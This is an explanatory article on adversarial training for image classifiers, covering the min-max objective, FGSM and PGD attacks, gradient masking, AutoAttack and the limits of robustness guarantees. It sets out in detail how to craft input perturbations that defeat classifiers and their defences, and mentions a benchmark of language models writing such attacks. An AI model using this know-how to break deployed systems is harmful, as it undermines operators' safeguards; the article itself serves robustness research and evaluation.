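# Adversarial training: how alternating attacks and weight updates approximate a min-max problem, and which guarantees are missing

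## The robust training problem and three kinds of guarantee

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. It alternates between an attack, which searches for changes to the training inputs that raise the current network's error, and an ordinary weight update, which lowers the error on those changed inputs. This loop approximates a min-max problem (minimising a maximum) that nobody can solve exactly for networks of practical size. Networks trained this way withstand attacks far better than ordinary ones, but the training does not prove that they are robust.

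Researchers developed adversarial training mainly on image classifiers. A classifier takes an image $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns a probability for each of $k$ classes. Its output depends on its weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to $y$. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over a set of labelled examples.

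An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted every number in a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person can't see the difference, but it changed the answer given by GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time. *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives the classes usually quoted for this kind of failure, "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after it.

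### What the attacker may do

Training a network against small changes to its input, or proving anything about them, requires a definition of "small". The threat model provides it by stating the set $S$ of changes $\delta$ that an attacker may add to an input. Security practitioners use the term "threat model" more broadly. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (2025), also covers the attacker's goals and knowledge. In the mathematics of robust training, the threat model consists almost entirely of $S$, and the attacker is assumed to know the network completely.

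Most work takes $S$ to be a norm ball, the set of all changes whose size under some norm is at most a radius $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures a change by its largest shift in any single number, so the condition is $\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$. The usual radius on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses this radius, written as $\varepsilon = 8$, and so does *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024).

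The fraction 8/255 comes from the way computers store pictures. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides these by 255 to get numbers between 0 and 1. With a radius of 8/255, the attacker can change each value by up to 8 steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each in its own direction. For MNIST, a collection of grey-scale handwritten digits, the usual radius is much larger, 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, because the images are nearly black and white.

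The $\ell_2$ norm measures a change by its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. With a radius of 0.5, the attacker could move one colour value by half its range, or move all 3,072 values by a little over 2 steps out of 255 each. The first change far exceeds the 8/255 limit, while a change that uses the full 8 steps everywhere has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. Neither ball contains the other, so a guarantee for one does not cover the other.

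Norm balls are a crude approximation of the set of images that look the same to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel usually takes it far outside the ball, though nobody would notice the change. Mądry and colleagues list better notions of perceptual similarity as future work. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds that natural shifts in the data need not fit the threat model behind a robustness guarantee. For example, a network that is provably robust in an $\ell_\infty$ ball can still misclassify images taken in fog.

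### The min-max problem

With the threat model fixed, the goal of adversarial training fits on one line. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In words, the problem is to choose the weights that give the lowest average loss when an attacker who knows those weights replaces every example with its worst allowed version. The quantity in brackets is the worst-case loss on one example. Its average $\rho(\theta)$ over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is the robust risk. The attacker picks a separate $\delta$ for each example. The training loop has a step for each operator. The inner step, which corresponds to the maximum, searches for a harmful $\delta$ with the weights fixed, and the outer step, which corresponds to the minimum, updates the weights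 with the attacked inputs fixed.

Goodfellow and colleagues found on MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, that adding random noise of the same size as the attack during training gave almost no protection. An undefended network got 89.4% of attacked digits wrong. Training on attacked digits reduced the error to 17.9%, while training with random noise left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Their explanation is that zero-mean noise averages to zero along any given direction, so it almost never pushes the input the way an attacker would.

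For very simple models the inner maximum has a formula. Take logistic regression, which separates two classes $y \in \{-1, +1\}$ by the sign of a score $w^\top x + b$ and has loss $\log(1 + e^{-y(w^\top x + b)})$. An attacker confined to the $\ell_\infty$ ball does the most damage by moving every input value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which worsens the score by exactly $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is then

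$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)}\big),$$

and the min-max problem collapses into an ordinary minimisation. The damage can be enormous even here. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Deep networks have no such formula, and most of the trouble with adversarial training starts there.

### Why a small value would be a guarantee, and why an attack cannot supply one

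The maximum is taken over every allowed change, including those that no known attack would find. If the worst-case cross-entropy loss at an input is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it, because a misclassified input has a probability of at most one half on the correct class and therefore a loss of at least $\log 2$. Since the loss is never negative, a robust risk of $\rho(\theta)$ also means that at most a share $\rho(\theta)/\log 2$ of the data can be attacked successfully. A robust risk of 0.07, for example, would cap that share at about 10%.

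The catch is that nobody observes $\rho(\theta)$. An attack returns one particular change $\hat\delta$ from $S$, and the loss at $\hat\delta$ can only equal the maximum or fall short of it. A stronger attack might always have done more. To bound the maximum from above takes a different kind of computation, one that reasons about the whole set $S$ at once, for instance by pushing intervals through the layers of the network. Put together, the two give a sandwich:

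$$\underbrace{L(\theta, x+\hat\delta, y)}_{\text{attack loss}} \ \le\ \underbrace{\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)}_{\text{worst-case loss}} \ \le\ \underbrace{\overline{L}(\theta, x, y)}_{\text{proven bound}}.$$

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand term. This gives no guarantee, because the maximum can be large even when its lower bound is small. Lowering the right-hand term, an upper bound, would give a guarantee, but the bound may be so loose that training against it damages the network.

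The upper and lower bounds for accuracy are the reverse of those for loss. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a given attack, is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because it counts only the inputs for which a verifier, a program that proves or refutes robustness at one input, has proved that no allowed change alters the correct classification. For this reason, *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021) describes attacks as the upper bound on robustness and verification as the lower bound.

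The gap on the attack side appears in practice. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack, all within the same 8/255 ball. Its true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%, and these measurements give no lower bound. Stronger attacks have also defeated some defences outright. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found adversarial examples against defensive distillation with stronger attacks, after existing attacks had failed to find any.

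### Where the formulation came from

Abraham Wald introduced the idea of minimising a maximum into statistics in 1939, according to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008). Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, defined a minimax solution as a decision rule whose largest risk, over all the distributions that might have produced the data, is as small as possible. He thought it reasonable when the statistician has no prior probabilities for those distributions. Robust optimisation later applied the same worst-case approach to problems with uncertain data, where the solution must work for every value in an "uncertainty set". Adversarial training also minimises a maximum, but takes it over small edits to each input instead of over unknown distributions.

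Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started the modern line of work with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a general-purpose optimiser to find tiny changes that made a network label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than 2 steps out of 255. They also tried the obvious remedy, training on a pool of adversarial examples that they kept replenishing, but each example needed its own slow optimisation. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs only one gradient. They trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked loss, and noted that the procedure could be seen as minimising worst-case error or as a game against an adversary.

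In November 2015, two groups started from the min-max problem. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, objected that earlier methods were heuristics with no analysis showing that the resulting classifiers were robust. They argued that a classifier learned from the min-max problem would be "inherently robust". This is true if the problem is solved exactly and the resulting value is small, but their algorithm, like all later ones, only approximates the solution. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, used robust optimisation, with $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ balls as the uncertainty sets. They called the exact inner maximum intractable in general, so they took one gradient step up in $\delta$ followed by one step down in $\theta$.

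Accuracy against a single attack can greatly overstate robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$, tested only with FGSM. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give that grey image a single label, which is right about one time in ten if the ten classes are equally common. The true robust accuracy was therefore at most about 10%, at least about 60 points below the reported figure.

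Mądry and colleagues kept the formula and strengthened the inner step. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack of many small steps, and argued from experiments that it solves the inner problem about as well as any method that relies on gradients can. Most later work starts from their form of adversarial training. Their abstract promises "a concrete security guarantee", and the min-max problem does specify one, but they only measured how the trained networks performed under attack. They concede that isolated, much higher maxima of the loss could exist where PGD does not find them.

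### Three questions that people run together

"Does adversarial training work?" hides at least three questions, and a good answer to one of them settles neither of the others.

The convergence question is whether the loop reaches weights with a low worst-case loss on the training data. The outer problem is non-convex in $\theta$ and the inner one is non-concave in $\delta$, so textbook theorems do not apply directly. Mądry and colleagues saw the attacked training loss fall steadily, which is encouraging, but that loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training can also settle on a poor solution. When they trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image.

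The generalisation question is whether robustness on the training examples carries over to new ones. Huang and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues wrote their objective as a sum over a finite training set, whereas Mądry and colleagues wrote an expectation over the whole distribution. The training loop only works on the sum, so even solving both the inner and the outer problem perfectly would leave the gap between the sum and the expectation unexplained.

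Verification tries to prove that no allowed change to a given input alters a finished network's answer. Each proof covers only that input. The logic of the proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained, but training strongly affects whether a proof exists and how long it takes to find. Zhang describes exact verification as NP-complete, with running times of hours even for small networks. Faster methods therefore compute a bound instead, which may fail to certify inputs that are in fact robust.

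Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, give different guarantees for training data and new examples. They train against a proven upper bound, which yields classifiers that are provably robust on the training data. On new examples, the method is guaranteed to detect every adversarial example but may also flag harmless inputs. The proof does not establish how often these false alarms will occur, because that depends on generalisation.

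The following sections describe the attack step, the weight update, and the complete training loop, including versions that need less computation. They then cover convergence, generalisation and verification.

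## How the attack step works

The inner step aims to find the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. This problem is NP-hard, as Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) point out in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*. No known algorithm solves it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size, so practical attacks search for a good change rather than the best one.

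Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. Backpropagation, which training already uses to compute the gradient with respect to the weights, can compute this gradient too. Each entry $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as the $i$-th input value rises.

### FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

FGSM treats the loss near $x$ as if it were linear:

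$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g \cdot \delta .$$

Only the second term depends on $\delta$, so the attack has to maximise $g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$. In the $\ell_\infty$ ball each $\delta_i$ can take any value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. The largest possible contribution of the $i$-th value is therefore $\varepsilon |g_i|$, at $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. Adding these up gives

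$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon \|g\|_1, \qquad \delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

The $\ell_1$ norm appears because it is the dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Zhao uses Hölder's inequality to show that, in general, the maximum over an $\ell_p$ ball is $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For the $\ell_2$ ball, the best change is $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, a step along the gradient. For the $\ell_1$ ball, the best change applies all of $\varepsilon$ to the one input value whose gradient is largest in magnitude.

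A linear classifier with two inputs illustrates FGSM. Its weights are $w = (3, -1)$, it has no bias, and the input $x = (0.5, 0.2)$ has the label $+1$. The margin $y\,w^\top x$ is $1.5 - 0.2 = 1.3$, which is positive, so the classification is correct. The loss rises as the margin falls, so its gradient with respect to $x$ points along $-w$ and has the signs $(-, +)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, FGSM returns $\delta = (-0.4, +0.4)$. The attacked input is $(0.1, 0.6)$, and its margin is $0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3$, so the classification is now wrong. The margin fell by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$, the largest fall possible within the $\ell_\infty$ ball. An $\ell_2$ ball of the same radius allows a fall of only $0.4 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 1.26$, which would leave the classification correct with a margin of about 0.04.

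FGSM finds the worst point here even though it underestimates the loss there. The logistic loss starts at 0.24. The linear approximation gives 0.58 at the attacked point, but the true loss there is 0.85. This error doesn't change which point FGSM picks, because the true loss and its approximation both increase as the margin shrinks, so they peak at the same corner of the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression in this sense.

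Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear model's score. If the model has $n$ weights with an average absolute value of $m$, FGSM shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the shift is about $96m$. If all the weights have the same size, changing each value up or down at random by $\varepsilon$ typically shifts the score by only $1.7m$, because the effects mostly cancel.

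Deep networks are not linear across the whole ball. Most are piecewise linear because they use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which has a kink at zero. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traces these pieces exactly and shows that an input and its FGSM counterpart lie on different pieces. It also shows that the network bends more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. These results contradict Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption that the network is linear around the input. FGSM can still succeed because a function can rise overall despite many bends, but the corner FGSM picks may not be the worst point in the ball.

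### PGD: many small steps

PGD copes with the bends by taking small steps and computing a new gradient after each one. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a starting change $\delta$ uniformly at random from the ball.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at $x + \delta$.
3. Add $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ to $\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
4. Project back into the allowed set: cut every entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, then cut every entry of $x + \delta$ to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is still an image.
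5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget of $T$ steps runs out.
6. Restart from a new random point as often as the budget allows, and keep the change with the highest loss.

Suppose a colour value is 120 in the original image and 127 after some steps, with $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$ on the 0-to-255 scale. If the next step raises it to 129, the projection returns it to 128. The seven steps used in training on CIFAR-10 by Mądry and colleagues can move a value by up to 14, which is enough to get from the middle of the ball to its edge but not from one edge to the other, a distance of 16. Mądry and colleagues used the sign of the gradient instead of the gradient itself because each step then moves every value by exactly $\alpha$, regardless of the gradient's size, which makes the step size easier to set.

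Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so twenty steps with ten restarts take about 200 times as much computation as FGSM. Restarts can strengthen an attack more than extra steps do. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, increasing the attack from 40 to 100 steps lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, while repeating the 40-step attack from twenty starting points lowered it to 90.4%.

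The $\ell_2$ variant changes two lines. The step becomes $\alpha g/\|g\|_2$, which has length $\alpha$ and points along the gradient. If $\delta$ is longer than $\varepsilon$, the projection multiplies it by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$ to shrink it to length $\varepsilon$. Pixel values must also stay within their limits, and clipping and shrinking one after the other does not generally give the nearest allowed point. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) recommends clipping first and then shrinking, which does give an allowed point. For most other distance measures, the projection has no formula, so this form of PGD does not apply.

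In the linear example, PGD would do no better than FGSM, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere and every start leads to the same corner. Extra steps help only where the signs change inside the ball. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measured this effect with Frank-Wolfe, a related attack that repeatedly moves part of the way towards the current FGSM corner. If the signs never change, the attack keeps heading for one corner, and the total change to the input is as long as the ball permits. Sign changes make the moves partly cancel, which shortens the total change. On CIFAR-10, with three network designs, the changes had nearly the maximum length for adversarially trained networks and were clearly shorter for ordinary networks. So the loss of an adversarially trained network is closer to linear within the ball, and additional steps soon add little.

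### A loss on which PGD usually fails

PGD climbs from wherever it starts, and it can climb the wrong hill. One dimension is enough to show it. Let the allowed changes be the numbers from $-1$ to $1$, and let the loss be

$$L(\delta) = -\delta + \mathrm{ReLU}(4\delta - 1).$$

The loss has slope $-1$ below $\delta = 0.25$, where the ReLU term is zero, and slope $+3$ above it. It therefore peaks at both ends of the interval, with $L(-1) = 1$ and the true maximum $L(1) = 2$.

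From any start below 0.25, the gradient is negative, so PGD moves left until it stops at $-1$, where the loss is 1. This includes a start at the unchanged input, $\delta = 0$. Changing the step size does not help, because every step still goes left. A uniform random start falls below 0.25 with probability $1.25/2 = 62.5\%$. Five independent restarts all miss the maximum with probability $0.625^5$, about 9.5%, and it takes fifteen restarts to bring that probability below one in a thousand.

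A failed run that ends at $\delta = -1$ looks like a successful one, because the loss has stopped rising and any small allowed move would lower it. If the network misclassified the input only where the loss exceeds 1.5, a tester who saw PGD stop at a loss of 1 would record the input as robust. Restarts are much less useful in higher dimensions. If the total loss is the sum of ten copies of this function, one for each of ten input coordinates, a run finds the maximum only if all ten coordinates start above 0.25, which happens about once in 18,000 tries.

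### What 100,000 restarts found

Mądry and colleagues tested whether real networks have hidden peaks of this kind. For each of five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the $\ell_\infty$ ball and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be, and the changes to the image were nearly at right angles to one another. The loss dipped along a straight line between two end points, so these were separate peaks, although even the dip was well above the loss at a random point. But the peaks were almost equally high, and the 100,000 final losses for each image formed a narrow cluster without outliers. These losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

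They conjectured from this that an attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find significantly better maxima than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that the attack uses only first derivatives. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to withstand opponents with limited computing power.

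Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated, much higher maxima could exist, and the clustering of final losses is only weak evidence against this. Suppose the loss is the sum of 3,072 copies of the one-dimensional loss above, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image. Every run of PGD sends each coordinate to $+1$ with probability 37.5% and to $-1$ otherwise. The end points are then far apart, at angles of about 86° to one another. The final losses average 4,224, and in 100,000 restarts practically all of them would lie within 120 of that average. The true maximum is 6,144. The pattern that Mądry and colleagues observed can therefore arise even when every run falls far short of the maximum. This construction is artificial, and trained networks may well behave better. Stronger evidence for the conjecture is that attacks built differently mostly fail to do much better than PGD on networks trained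 this way.

### How gradient attacks fail as tests

Many published defences looked robust only because the gradient was useless to the attacker, a problem called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat model each paper had chosen. Four of the defences, tested on their own, fell to 0% accuracy.

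They distinguish three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient, and give a remedy for each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. If a defence rounds every input value to the nearest tenth before classifying it, the output doesn't react to tiny changes, the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. The remedy is to run the network forwards with the rounding and compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there.
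- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly transform the input or the network, so that a single gradient reflects a single random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defence feeds the input through a long chain of computations before the classifier. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient need not pass through the chain.

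Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs, each of which would be impossible, or nearly so, if the gradient attack were finding the maximum: a one-step attack does better than a multi-step one; an attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access; an attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some inputs; random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none; and a larger radius does not lead to more successful attacks.

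A defence can be unsound even if it shows none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, using defences that inject random noise into the network. Researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case.

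In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues judged that adversarial training with PGD does not obfuscate gradients. Their attacks did not reduce the trained model's accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

Masking can also happen by accident, through the scale of the network's outputs. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities $p_i$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

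$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

so every term shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain of the correct class. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 20. Then $1 - p_y$ is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1, and the first term disappears. With a lead above about 104, the probability of the wrong class is too small for the computer to represent, and the second term disappears as well. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would cause this in almost any network without altering a single classification.

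*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues in which nearly all the entries of the gradient were zero. PGD on the cross-entropy loss was ineffective against this network. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the attack much stronger.

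*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives how large these rounding errors can get and which logit scale minimizes them. Its attack divides the logits by the gap between the two highest and multiplies them by a constant $t$. With two classes, the size of the computed gradient is then proportional to $t/(1 + e^t)$, which peaks near $t = 1.28$. An earlier version used $t = 1$ because it worked well in experiments. Yu and colleagues report that the new scaling gives stronger attacks than both the earlier version and cross-entropy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Other attacks avoid the problem by replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on the margin between classes.

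The third cause of failure is the fixed step size, which may make PGD repeatedly overshoot a peak in the loss or approach it too slowly. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations whatever the step size, so a large number of iterations is weak evidence that an attack is strong.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the ball, and shortens them automatically. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. Each step also carries over some of the previous movement. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 of 43 networks. Its average robust accuracy was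 slightly lower, meaning a stronger attack, at 54.0% against 54.8% for the best single version of PGD. No step-size rule helps with the one-dimensional loss above, where the gradient points away from the maximum.

### AutoAttack

Since attacks fail for different reasons, Croce and Hein combined four of them into a fixed test that leaves the user nothing to tune. AutoAttack consists of:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss;
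- Auto-PGD on a loss that is insensitive to the scale of the logits, aimed in turn at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classification instead of the highest loss within a fixed ball;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, but makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, for up to 5,000 queries to the network.

The first three run for 100 iterations per attempt. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

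Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recently published defences and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8 of them. One MNIST network fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original test had used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, far more computation than AutoAttack needs. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised defences, averaging gradients over 20 draws, and seven lost more than 10 points.

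The results for individual attacks show why the mixture matters. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after each attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. The second CIFAR-10 network is from Atzmon and colleagues, and the third is from Xiao and colleagues.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
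| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 52.40 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67% on the network with vanishing gradients, while the other three attacks roughly halved it. On the network of Xiao and colleagues, FAB found no adversarial examples, and random search was by far the most effective attack.

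The table mostly supports Mądry and colleagues' conjecture. Three years of better attacks lowered their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack by only three points. On the MNIST network, however, the strongest single attack was the one that uses no gradients. This does not refute the conjecture, which covers only first-order attacks, but it shows that resisting first-order attacks is a weaker property than being robust. The sum of 3,072 losses above illustrates the same difference. Random search would do well on it, because switching any one coordinate from $-1$ to $+1$ raises the loss by 1, even though the gradient at $-1$ points the other way.

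### Stronger and more reliable attacks since then

AutoAttack is still the standard attack for testing defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the evaluation tool for RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust networks. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

One weakness is that it stops after a fixed number of iterations. Liang and colleagues ran two of its components for much longer on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 ImageNet images. The number of iterations needed to reach the best result varied widely between images, and the default limit was usually too low. Their own solver checks whether it has reached a stationary point, where no small allowed move raises the loss, and reports when it has not. This check can detect a search that ended too soon, but not one that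 ended on the wrong peak, such as $\delta = -1$ in the one-dimensional example.

Running time is another problem. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, note that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the network took to train. They built a single attack to replace much of it. The attack first runs PGD either to raise the probability of the most likely wrong class or to lower that of the correct class, alternating between restarts. It then continues from the resulting input, using the difference between the two probabilities as its objective. On 29 of the top networks on RobustBench, it outperformed the existing single attacks. They also ran it on a million images and found that robustness on this larger set differed significantly from robustness on the usual ImageNet test images.

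*AttackBench* (2024) points out that people who propose a new attack compare it with others using their own settings and number of queries, which tends to favour the new attack. Under an equal query budget, it also found programming faults that keep many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) examined whether robustness can be judged from the way an attack unfolds, and not only from its end result. The study recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 clothing images per network, for small networks trained at different radii. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracy had much the same average loss curves and gradient-direction stability. Only the step at which the network first gave a wrong answer separated them clearly. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a smooth loss curve shouldn't be taken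 as a sign of a reliable test.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, also lists gradient masking as an unsettled problem and cites two recent forms. Certain settings of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients and inflate the measured robustness. Defences that clean the input with an image-generating diffusion model have also looked stronger than they are, because the software computed the gradient through the diffusion model incorrectly. According to the review, no single procedure yet handles all kinds of defences.

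Breaking an unusual defence has therefore remained a job for specialists, who study how it works and write an attack to fit. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They also tested whether language models could do this work, giving them a paper and its code and asking for a program that produces adversarial examples. The best success rate was 21% on 51 implementations taken from real research code, and 75% on 24 simplified versions written for teaching. The models tested were from early 2025, and the much stronger ones available now would probably break more.

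## When the weight update lowers the worst-case loss

The outer step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss at the attacked input $x+\hat\delta$. If the step is small enough, it lowers the loss at that input. But training is supposed to lower the worst-case loss, and after the weights move, a different change to the input may cause the highest loss.

Let $g(\theta,\delta) = L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ be the loss on one example under the change $\delta$, and let

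$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} g(\theta,\delta)$$

be its worst-case loss. Gradient descent on $\phi$ needs the gradient of a maximum. It isn't obvious that this gradient exists, or that anyone can compute it without knowing how the worst change moves as the weights change.

### Danskin's theorem

Mądry and colleagues justify the update with a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s, in work on allocating weapons. The theorem assumes that $S$ is compact (a norm ball is), that $g$ is continuous, and that $g$ has a gradient in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, which varies continuously with $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. Under these assumptions $\phi$ has a derivative in every direction $h$:

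$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all maximisers, the changes that reach the worst-case loss at $\theta$. The derivative is one-sided. It gives the rate at which $\phi$ starts to change as the weights move along $h$, and it need not be the negative of the rate along $-h$. Only the maximisers count, because a short enough step cannot lift any lower point to the top. Among the maximisers, the one where the loss rises fastest sets the rate.

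If there is only one maximiser $\delta^*$, the formula reduces to $h \cdot \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$. This is linear in $h$, so $\phi$ has an ordinary gradient, and

$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*).$$

The update can therefore hold the attacked input fixed, even though the worst change depends on the weights. This works because the worst-case loss $\phi(\theta')$ is at least $g(\theta',\delta^*)$ for any other weights $\theta'$, and the two are equal at $\theta$. The difference $\phi - g(\cdot,\delta^*)$ is thus smallest at $\theta$, so its gradient there must be zero.

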